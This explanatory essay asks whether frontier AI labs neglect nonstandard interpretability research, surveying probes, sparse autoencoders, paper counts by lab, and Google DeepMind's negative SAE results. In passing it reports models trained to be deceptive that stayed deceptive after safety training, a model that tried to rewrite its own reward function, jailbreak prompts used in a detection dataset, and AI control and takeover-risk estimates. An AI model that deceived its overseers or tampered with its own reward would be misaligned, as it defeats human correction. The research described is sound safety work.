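# Do frontier AI labs neglect nonstandard interpretability research? The evidence against the claim

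## The neglect claim and what would count against it

Interpretability research studies how AI models arrive at their outputs. It is needed because developers train these models instead of programming their behaviour directly. A programmer writes ordinary software line by line and can usually find the line behind a given behaviour. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and nobody chooses what any single weight does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, as saying that developers are "sort of growing it". Developers can test how the model behaves, but a test alone does not explain the behaviour.

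Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that looks for explanations inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), gives the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind what networks can do. The field is small and recent. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years. The review was written by researchers from Google DeepMind, universities such as Harvard and MIT, and small independent organisations such as Apollo Research and Timaeus.

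Some independent researchers and some of their funders believe that frontier labs leave certain kinds of interpretability research undone, so outsiders must do it. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general models, mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Axios reported in September 2026 that every frontier lab has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing, so the dispute is over which kinds of interpretability work the labs neglect. It is hard to follow without knowing something about the methods.

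### The basic methods

A language model splits text into small pieces, roughly words, and passes each piece through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the piece as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed once training ends. A list of *n* numbers is a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and much of the field relies on the hypothesis that directions in this space represent concepts. If there is a direction for French, the activations of a French sentence lie far along it. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

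A linear probe tests for one such direction. The researcher collects activations from inputs that have some property, such as being a request for help with a cyberattack, and from inputs that lack it. She then fits a list of numbers *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·x + b* is positive for activations *x* with the property and negative for the rest. Evaluating this expression takes so little computation that a company can run the probe while the model serves customers. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that probes are "really simple, really boring" and that they work. But probes detect only properties that researchers thought to look for, and an accurate probe does not prove that the model uses the direction.

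Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find features without knowing them in advance. The obstacle is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which it can do by giving them directions that are nearly, but not quite, at right angles, and as a result a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. An SAE is a separate network that turns the activations *x* into a much longer list of coefficients *f*, almost all of them zero for any one input, and then rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of learned directions:

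x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. When this goes well, each direction *d* matches one recognisable concept, which a person or another language model can name by reading the texts that activate it. Eric Ho, chief executive of the interpretability company Goodfire, said in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that the technique had scaled to a model with 671 billion parameters. He also acknowledged that the concepts "aren't totally clean yet". Google DeepMind has published negative results with SAEs.

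A transcoder has the same sparse coefficients and learned dictionary as an SAE, but is trained to predict something different. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that turns one list of numbers into another. While an SAE reconstructs its own input, a transcoder receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its training error is ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². A researcher can then trace which input concepts produce which output concepts, whereas an SAE shows only which concepts are present at one point. This adds a new source of error, because the transcoder may compute the right output in a different way from the MLP.

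A circuit is a small set of connected components that carries out one behaviour. Ho's example, from early work at OpenAI, is a circuit that detects cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. To check a proposed circuit, researchers switch a component off, or replace its activations with those from another input, and see whether the behaviour changes as it should if the proposal is correct.

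Such checks bear on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the original model computes. People who want high faithfulness tend to pursue ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a model almost completely. Pragmatic interpretability accepts partial understanding if it is enough to solve a specific safety problem. The nonprofit Principles of Intelligence takes the ambitious approach. *Introducing PIRAMID* announced the nonprofit's research division, which applies statistical physics to neural networks, but conceded that complete reverse-engineering is neither necessary nor sufficient for its larger goal of keeping AI systems aligned with human intent as they grow more capable.

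### The claim in its holders' words

In 2023 a team that included Jesse Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet asked for money on Manifund, a funding platform, to test an agenda called developmental interpretability. Most interpretability research examines a finished model, but this team wanted to examine training for phase transitions, changes at which new structure forms in the network. Their mathematics came from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. They wrote that "this agenda and its impact would not exist without us" and expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

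The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another nonprofit, looks for mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour in training that would predict its behaviour elsewhere. Its executive director wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that "the safety community is undervaluing this type of work". This complaint is milder, and it is about the whole community rather than the labs in particular.

In a February 2026 press release, reposted by Venture Capital Access Online, Goodfire called itself one of the "neolabs", firms pursuing breakthroughs "neglected by 'scaling labs' such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind". These breakthroughs are new ways of training models, and Goodfire's approach is interpretability. Its examples of scaling labs do not include Anthropic, which is an investor in Goodfire.

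None of these statements makes the full claim that labs will not do a given kind of interpretability research. Hoogland and Murfet's developmental interpretability team did not mention labs, ARC's director did not single them out, and Goodfire was discussing something broader than interpretability. All three also had something to ask for. Hoogland and Murfet's team wanted a grant, ARC was hiring, and Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million from investors. One might answer that this is to be expected, since people who think that work is neglected are the ones who start organisations to do it. But evidence about the labs has to come from the labs' own record.

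Two related arguments are easy to confuse with the neglect claim. People who make the claim usually explain neglect by incentives: a company in a race will favour work that helps its current products. This is a reason to expect neglect, but it doesn't prove it. Others defend outside research for its independence. Ho told Sequoia Capital that researchers inside a lab usually study their lab's own models, while Goodfire can compare models of language, images and genomes. *Introducing Transluce*, written by the founders of the nonprofit lab Transluce, argues that partnerships with outsiders would help hold companies' internal assessments to a publicly vetted standard. Both points about independence could be right even if the labs did not neglect nonstandard research.

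### Absence, underinvestment and lag

"Neglect" can mean that no lab does the work (absence), that labs do less of it than its value warrants (underinvestment), or that labs start later than outsiders and then catch up (lag). Suppose an outside group publishes a method in 2023. In 2025 two researchers at a frontier lab publish a paper that uses it, and the lab never returns to the subject. Absence is false, even if the paper is poor. Underinvestment could still be true, because two people working for a few months may be far too little. Lag is also false, because the lab started late but never caught up.

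Absence is therefore the easiest reading to refute, but it is hard to establish because labs do not publish everything they do. A search that finds no lab paper shows only that the work is missing from the public record.

Showing that labs underinvest requires a measure of effort and a view of what the work is worth. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* gives an estimate of 10 to 50 full-time staff for the whole area. That range is wide, and it does not separate lab employees from everyone else. Judging the labs would require knowing how many of these people they employ and how many of their staff do other interpretability work.

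Reasonable people will disagree about how valuable the research is, and ARC's director is unusually open about the numbers behind one such view. The director puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, and ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Together with smaller benefits, this would reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for instance, 20% to 19.6%, which would be an excellent result for a small organisation. But ARC's plan depends on the assumption that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour through training, and the director thinks this is less than 50% likely to be true. Someone who put the chance at 1% could look at the same staff numbers and conclude that nothing is undervalued, and neither a lab paper nor a headcount could settle that disagreement.

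To test whether labs lag, we need to know when a method first appeared, when a lab first published on it or used it, and whether the lab continued the work. Manifund's own verdict on developmental interpretability comes close to the lag reading. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Jesse Richardson credited the platform's $143,200 in funding for the team that became Timaeus with "accelerating research by months". The founders had made the stronger claim that the agenda would not exist without them. Richardson calls his judgements low-confidence, and he was comparing Timaeus's progress with the slower progress it would have made without the funding, so his estimate does not show when a lab would have arrived at the same ideas.

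The difference matters to funders. If no lab would ever do the work, a grant is responsible for all of its value. If a lab would do it eighteen months later, the grant makes it happen eighteen months sooner, which may still be worth a lot when models change as fast as they do now.

### When a method counts as nonstandard

The claim that labs neglect nonstandard interpretability becomes impossible to refute if a critic defines "standard" as whatever labs do. Once a lab publishes on an unusual method, that method counts as standard, and the paper is no longer a counterexample. The claim is then true by definition, so we learn nothing about labs from it.

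Few people would argue this way on purpose, but it happens when someone applies today's labels to past work. SAEs are an example. Ho credits Lee Sharkey's group at Apollo Research with pioneering them for language models, and Anthropic with making them popular. By 2026 they were in common use. In *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, an account of a workshop that Principles of Intelligence held that April, "standard interpretability" includes methods to probe, steer and explain a model's internals, which would cover nearly every method described above. Under that label, Anthropic's SAE research was standard work, but if Ho has the history right, Anthropic had taken up an outsider's idea that was unusual at the time.

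In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) objects to a similar move in another dispute. Some sceptics hold that interpretability is only analysis, and when one of its techniques improves a model, they don't count the improvement as part of the field. Potts replies that they have "simply defined the field too narrowly".

The remedy is to label each method as standard or nonstandard when it first appears, and to keep that label even if lab practice later changes. Work is standard if it uses the methods that lab interpretability teams mostly publish on at that date, and nonstandard otherwise. A lab's own invention can therefore count as nonstandard if it departed from what lab teams were doing at the time, while an outside group's new variation on SAEs does not count if the labs had already adopted SAEs.

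The method also needs a clear definition. Developmental interpretability could mean any study of a model during training, which a lab could do without having heard of Timaeus, or only work that uses singular learning theory, which would include much less. Defenders of the neglect claim will be tempted to narrow the definition when a counterexample turns up, and opponents will be tempted to widen it, so the fair definition is the one the method's originators published.

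### Four questions for each case

According to *Announcing Timaeus*, Murfet, at the University of Melbourne, established the agenda behind developmental interpretability. A lab paper on it would therefore count as uptake, which means that a lab uses a method first published elsewhere or publishes its own work on it. A method that began inside a lab is evidence against absence, but it cannot be a case of lag.

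Labs seldom disclose how much they invest in a line of research, but the number of authors on a paper, the size of the models it studies and the number of follow-up papers are rough substitutes. Timaeus began with about $142,000, which is known because the grant was public.

Nanda (December 2025) describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could check its progress with today's models. Anyone who judged the lab by its earlier papers alone would overstate its present commitment to ambitious reverse-engineering.

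Evidence against the neglect claim should include whether anyone used the research. A paper that nobody builds on refutes the claim that no such research exists, but little else. A lab may also use research of a kind it has never published. Neuronpedia began as an idea for a game and became open-source infrastructure for interpretability research. According to *Regranting in 2026*, a review of Manifund's grants, DeepMind and Anthropic both use it. Neither lab had to build it, so a count of lab publications would miss their interest in it.

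## Incentives and publication counts: the systematic case for neglect

A single paper can show that labs do some nonstandard interpretability research, but only a survey of everything they publish could show a pattern of neglect. Delaney, Guest and Williams did such a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), covering Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that the companies would do anyway. The figures are now out of date, but the approach is still useful because it combines a count of papers with an analysis of what companies stand to gain from each kind of research.

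### What three labs published from 2022 to 2024

The survey covered what Delaney and colleagues call safe AI development, meaning technical research that makes AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They divided this research into eleven categories, based on published research agendas and expert advice. To find papers, they read through the three companies' websites. They also used a program to search a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the companies. They judged relevance from the title and abstract, and read further when in doubt. They then assigned each of the 80 remaining papers to the single category that fitted it best.

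The last column of the table gives the change in lab effort that Delaney and colleagues expected over the following few years.

| Category | Papers | Share | Expected change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large decline |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large decline |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large decline |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large decline |
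| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little added incentive |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Little added incentive |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Little added incentive |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Some increase |

Delaney and colleagues based their expectations on three incentives, asking whether research in each category would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation, or make its products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to give answers that human raters prefer, does well on all three, especially usefulness. Safety by design means replacing today's deep learning with something safer in principle, such as systems with a mathematical proof of their safety. It does badly because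 the public pays little attention to such long-term bets, regulators cannot easily require them, and they are unlikely to improve current products.

Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis. They acknowledged that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding all three companies, but thought it unclear how this would affect the choice between categories.

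### Interpretability and the methods inside it

Mechanistic interpretability was the second-largest category in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, so it is hard to argue that the labs as a group neglected it, though the case is stronger against Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Delaney and colleagues write that Anthropic produced "12 out of the 17 papers in this category", although their heading puts the total at 19. The 17 may be left over from the study's first version. IAPS's web page for the study describes 61 papers rather than 80, and Delaney and colleagues explain that faulty code had excluded some. If the 12 is right, Anthropic wrote between 63% and 71% of the papers, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI together wrote five to seven in two and a half years.

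That count is probably too low for Google DeepMind. Commenting on Zach Stein-Perlman's LessWrong post about the study (*IAPS*, 2024), Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the data missed about half of his lab's mechanistic interpretability output. He listed three missing papers, two more that would qualify if the category were as broad as the one for human feedback, and two blog posts that he considered as good as the Anthropic updates in the dataset. Oscar Delaney replied that neither search had turned up most of the papers, and that adding them by hand for one company would be inconsistent. He had counted Anthropic's updates because Anthropic called them papers on its website. Adding all seven of Conmy's items would bring the category to 26, and Anthropic's 12 would be less than half.

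So the correction strengthens the evidence that labs did interpretability research, and it weakens the idea that only Anthropic did. It doesn't help determine whether labs neglected some methods within interpretability, because the study doesn't divide the category by method. The table would look the same whether all 19 papers were about sparse autoencoders or each used a different technique. A paper on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, language models designed to be easier to interpret, would have added one to the total, as would another paper on an established method.

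The study's best support for the idea that companies neglect some research within a category comes from its discussion of human feedback. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do plenty of work in that category, but mostly on techniques that were ready for use. They expected less on debate, in which two copies of an AI argue before a human judge, because its benefits are further away and less certain. The same reasoning applies to interpretability, where a company that follows its incentives should prefer linear probes to a theory of how structure forms during training. It can run a probe on a live product this year, while the theory may take many years to become useful, if it ever does.

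Delaney and colleagues did not take this step, and their account of the incentives for interpretability is mixed. Customers hardly notice such research, but it impresses technical people labs want to hire. Rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable would benefit companies ahead in interpretability, but progress might also encourage governments to write such rules. Understanding models better could improve products, but only indirectly. If recruitment is the strongest of these motives, it may even favour unusual work, since a new method can impress a prospective employee more than another refinement of an old one.

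Shallow Review's later *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* sorts about 200 papers by method into 14 groups. Sparse coding, the family that includes sparse autoencoders, has 44 papers and reverse engineering has 33, together 38% of the total. Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability has 14, and causal abstraction, which checks whether a network implements a specified algorithm, has three. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights instead of its activations, has no group of its own. But the list doesn't separate the labs' papers from the rest of the field's, and Delaney and colleagues counted by lab but not by method. Measuring neglect of nonstandard interpretability would require counting each lab's papers by method.

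### A wider count and a different gap

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (the same three labs plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. It classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Interpretability is one of eight categories, and again the count does not divide it by method.

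Strauss and colleagues also think that commercial incentives distort research, but the gap they found is in research on high-risk areas of deployment such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with these areas. Corporate safety research was concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Their explanation is that a company can lose customers, or face lawsuits and regulation, if it publishes evidence that its product is harming people.

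They cite Anthropic's interpretability work as an example of misplaced priorities rather than of neglected research, because Anthropic announced it while documenting real misuse of its models that, in their view, had not led to enough research on safeguards after deployment. They blame commercial motives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a concern with unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. Someone who believes that labs neglect ambitious interpretability would probably say that the labs have too little of this concern. Both sides can cite the profit motive, which suggests that it doesn't by itself predict very precisely which research a lab will drop.

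### The forecast about model organisms

Delaney and colleagues named three areas that might be slow to progress without outside funding: multi-agent safety, safety by design, and model organisms of misalignment. A model organism is an AI system that researchers deliberately build with a dangerous trait so they can study it. The one paper in the model organisms category was by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to be deceptive and found that they generally stayed deceptive after safety training.

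There were plausible reasons to expect little more of this work. News that a company had built a deceptive AI could frighten the public. The results could strengthen the case for regulation and make the company easier to sue if it could be shown to have known of a danger. Because model organisms are simpler than the best current systems, a company learns little from them about improving its products.

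A fair test would count the papers on model organisms that the three labs led in 2025 and 2026, but the later surveys do not include that number. The survey by Strauss and colleagues ends in March 2025 and puts model deception under alignment. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts papers at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and places only five of its 2,328 safety papers in its category for model organisms. That figure doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because it includes papers by any author and leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Another 34 papers are in a separate category for scheming and deception, which could easily include studies of models that researchers had trained to deceive.

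The forecast would be hard to refute even with a good count. Delaney and colleagues noted that Anthropic researchers had pioneered the area and might continue working in it despite the general incentives of AI companies. Several Anthropic papers would therefore be consistent with the forecast, and only substantial work by Google DeepMind or OpenAI would clearly contradict it. The count also depends on how papers are categorized, since moving one paper into a category that contains only one doubles its count. For example, Delaney and colleagues discuss under power-seeking an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, but they note that it overlaps with model organisms.

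A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post found a weakness in the reasoning about regulation. If a company tried to build a misaligned model and found it difficult, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than many people fear, and it would weaken the case for new rules. Whether the research is in the company's interest therefore depends on what the company expects to find.

The same commenter asked why control was not on the list of areas that need outside help. Control research aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check the code that a stronger one writes. The labs had published nothing on control and had little to gain from it, yet Delaney and colleagues expected some increase. They explained in the forecast that they saw no reason why control would conflict with a company's incentives, and that labs would be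 more likely to take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising. They did see a conflict for model organisms, because studying them might harm the company that did so.

Most nonstandard interpretability research resembles control more than model organisms. A new way of decomposing a network's weights may bring a lab no profit for years, but it is unlikely to frighten the public or invite a lawsuit. If labs treat such research as Delaney and colleagues expected them to treat control, they will lag, starting once outsiders have made progress. If they treat it like safety by design, they will avoid it because the benefits are too distant. The three incentives are compatible with either outcome.

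### What a count of papers leaves out

Delaney and colleagues point out that safety research can also make a model more capable, so labs may keep it from competitors. They consider interpretability fairly unproblematic to publish, so secrecy should affect it less than work on defences against attacks, where a paper could help the attackers. Even so, a falling publication count does not necessarily mean that a lab is doing less research. Strauss and colleagues found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that it may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and also that it has shifted from pure research towards its Gemini products, which would mean less research.

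The rule for assigning papers to a lab can change the result more than the lab's behaviour does. Suppose a Google DeepMind researcher supervises three university students and all four are authors of the paper, with a student listed first. Delaney and colleagues' rules would exclude the paper unless it appeared on the company's website. Strauss and colleagues divide credit by authorship, so they would credit Google DeepMind with a quarter of a paper. A method that counts any paper with an author from the lab would credit it with a whole paper. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 42 safety papers led by Google DeepMind and 107 with at least one Google DeepMind author.

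Searches for safety papers are particularly likely to miss nonstandard work. Delaney and colleagues searched titles for known safety terms, and so missed Google DeepMind's "Melting Pot 2.0", a test of cooperation between AI agents. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built by starting from about 350 and adding papers that cited at least three of them. Its author later found that it had missed two papers from the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, and expected it to under-represent blog posts and anything else without a preprint. A nonstandard method is likely to have an unfamiliar name, and papers about it are likely to cite fewer of the usual papers, so both kinds of search will tend to understate how much nonstandard work exists, in labs and outside them.

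Papers also differ greatly in importance. In Strauss and colleagues' data, OpenAI has the equivalent of 64 papers with 17,709 citations, while Carnegie Mellon University has 878 papers with 17,030. The OpenAI figure omits a paper on training models with human feedback that alone had about 13,000 citations. Counting citations instead is not a good remedy, because citations favour popular topics and a neglected method has few people to cite it. Stein-Perlman described the current method of judging labs' safety research as "count the papers (and maybe elicit vibes from friends)". He planned to have researchers score each paper for his *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, but gave up because he expected to struggle to find scorers. He also thought that a small lab deserves more credit than a large one for the same output, but that lab size was too hard to measure.

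Surveys also differ on what counts as safety research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared its own classification of 4,317 papers with an earlier one by Roytburg and Miller. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, it put only 27% under safety. For the 344 papers on explainability, which is close to interpretability, the figure was 19%, and the largest share went to a separate category for reliability. Two careful surveys of the same papers could therefore disagree about whether labs neglect interpretability because they define safety differently.

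### Research taste and available staff

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from incentives. In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, the pseudonymous writer plex (2024) compared interpretability to the American space programme, whose moon rockets used much the same technology as missiles aimed at Soviet cities. Plex argued that interpretability increasingly dominates alignment research because it also helps labs improve their models. If that is right, labs have a commercial reason to do too much interpretability, at least of the kinds that lead to better models.

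A rival explanation is that labs choose research much as university departments do, according to who is there and what they like. Before a method has produced clear results, a research leader's taste or a good engineer's availability can decide whether a lab tries it. Interpretability also attracts people for reasons unrelated to profit. Its projects are well defined, experiments give quick feedback, and someone trained in machine learning can start without first spending years learning philosophy or unfamiliar mathematics. It is also not obvious that interpretability has done much to make models more capable. If labs were choosing purely for commercial reasons, they could have put the same people on training methods with a more certain return.

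The publication record gives this explanation some support. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in the 2024 study. Incentives alone should have led Google DeepMind and OpenAI to similar research, since all three companies sell similar products and face similar regulators. Delaney and colleagues themselves suggest that Anthropic's particular values and history may explain the difference. Conmy's missing papers make the difference smaller but don't remove it, since they don't add to OpenAI's count. Staff changes also matter. OpenAI's Superalignment team used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in the older model GPT-2. OpenAI then disbanded the team, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, went to Anthropic to continue his safety research. These staff changes happened without any obvious change in OpenAI's incentives to understand its models.

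Incentives also influence taste and staffing, though. Managers hire people whose work they know how to evaluate, and experience in interpretability also prepares a researcher for ordinary, well-paid engineering jobs in machine learning. A scientist may drop a strange idea without being told to if colleagues with more useful projects get more computing power and praise. She may sincerely believe she is following her own judgement even though the company's needs have shaped it. Outsiders therefore have difficulty separating the two explanations, and a difference between labs, such as Anthropic's lead, is better evidence than anyone's account of their own motives.

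Even if taste explains most of what labs do, they may still underinvest in some methods. Researchers everywhere like quick feedback, so slow and difficult methods could be short of people outside the labs too. Shallow Review lists 44 papers on sparse coding and three on causal abstraction, which is consistent with this. Neglect that comes from taste may end when a lab hires one person who wants to work on the problem, whereas neglect that comes from the lab's business model will probably last as long as the business model does.

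## Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 it reported that SAEs had performed worse than linear probes on a practical safety task, and that it would do less SAE research as a result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and six teammates published this in a collection of notes that they did not think suited to a formal paper. A lab that wanted to protect its investment in SAEs could have left the notes unpublished.

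The team worried that nobody could tell a good SAE from a bad one. No one has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations and how few coefficients they needed. An SAE can improve on both measures without becoming more useful. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already enable something that simpler methods did not.

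### The harmful-intent experiment

The task was to detect from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. A harmful request counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do well on prompts unlike those in training. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning that it uses every number in the activations, so it can rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A sparse probe uses only a few of the SAE's coefficients, which researchers call latents. If each latent stands for a recognisable concept, such as violence, a sparse probe should rely on the relevant concepts rather than on accidental differences.

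The harmful training prompts came from the HarmBench dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. For the out-of-distribution test, which checks how a probe copes with unfamiliar material, the team used other datasets, including one of prompts that look toxic but are not. The training data included four jailbreaks, among them two role-play prompts and a string of characters found by an attack algorithm, and the test used two new ones. Both also included harmless trick prompts, such as asking how many words a harmful request contained (in training) or asking the model to repeat such a request in capitals (in the test). In total, there were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters.

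The team scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single latent could not even fit the training set. With about 20 latents, a probe fitted the training set and did well on the validation examples, but it was distinctly worse than the dense probe out of distribution, where Smith and colleagues had expected it to have the advantage. (Their notes are not quite consistent about the number of latents, since the detailed results have the gap largely closing from five.)

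One possible explanation for the SAEs' weaker performance was their training data. They came from Gemma Scope, a collection the team had released, and their training data didn't include the model's side of conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new ones entirely on chat data worked no better. The team also trained linear probes on the original SAEs' reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. This lowered scores by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on out-of-distribution ones, which suggests that the rest of the gap came from information the SAEs discarded, and that this information mattered mainly when the prompts were unfamiliar.

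The reason the sparse probes failed is less clear. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. Or the concept may be simple and the SAEs may have learned it badly, which better training could fix. Smith and colleagues guessed that both were partly true, and said they had become less sure that an ideal SAE should perform best in this comparison.

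A commenter on the notes thought the comparison between probes and SAEs was unfair. A probe trained on labelled examples is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined, whereas the attraction of SAEs is that they might find the model's own concepts. If the model's concept of harm differed slightly from the one in the datasets, an SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would do worse than a probe trained on the human one, even though researchers would learn more about the model from the SAE. The commenter suggested testing predictions of the model's behaviour instead, for example by predicting partway through a request whether the model would refuse it. This is a good objection to treating the experiment as a test of whether SAEs find real features. It matters less for the team's question, which was whether SAEs were useful for a job that people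 want done.

The SAEs did help the team find spurious differences between the two training datasets, a benefit the scores don't show. When the team inspected the latents that best separated the datasets, one seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca contained questions and the harmful examples did not. The team removed several such differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the dense probe too, since it could no longer learn to rely on them.

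### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They said they would still use SAEs, particularly to explore puzzling behaviour when researchers don't yet know what to look for, and might return to the research if someone made progress on the main problems. They also thought other people's work on SAEs was still valuable if it concentrated on understanding the method's limits. But they no longer expected SAEs or related methods, including transcoders, to transform interpretability soon, and they speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. They planned to study how training changes a model, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering.

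The DeepMind team called its own result disheartening but said that this result alone would not have changed its plans. The team also relied on three parallel projects, which found that SAEs did no better than simpler methods at probing, steering a model's behaviour, or making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was the most thorough of the parallel projects. The team collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each dataset, they chose whichever of five ordinary probing methods did best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on new data. They found no improvement. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the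 average result got slightly worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the problems harder in ways they thought would favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers rare, or mislabelled up to half of the examples. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test material differed from the training material, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it had learned something about the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

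A team at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues could not get that dataset, but they showed how such an advantage could arise. When SAE probes and baseline probes both used only the last token of a prompt, the SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole prompt. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline probes also had a good way of using the whole prompt, so much of the apparent benefit had come from comparing SAE probes with a weak baseline.

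They also found that simpler methods could do some of the investigative work for which Smith and colleagues had praised SAEs. In a well-known grammar dataset, one SAE latent responded to ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the dataset's labels were wrong. Logistic regression could also find such errors, though the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

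The paper gives only an MIT affiliation, but two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also signed the Google DeepMind notes, and Nanda was the senior author. Arthur Conmy, another signatory, co-wrote the study on forgetting dangerous knowledge. Only the steering study had no author from the team. So the evidence that persuaded Google DeepMind was less independent than it appears when the papers are listed separately. The overlap is also relevant to the neglect claim, because it shows members of a lab's team helping outside researchers publish evidence against a method in which the lab had invested.

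### Comparing SAEs with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), none of them from a frontier lab, later tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality are meaningful. They first created artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features, about 20 at a time, so that they could check which features an SAE had found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE they tried explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four found only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the best found 43%.

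Their second experiment used real activations from Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model. They compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some part stayed random. In one version, the directions an SAE normally learns stayed at their random starting points. In another, the directions could move only a limited distance from those points. In a third, random numbers chosen in advance determined which inputs activated each latent. The table gives the results for one popular type of SAE. Probing measures how well a single latent detects a concept, and editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

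| Version of the SAE | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

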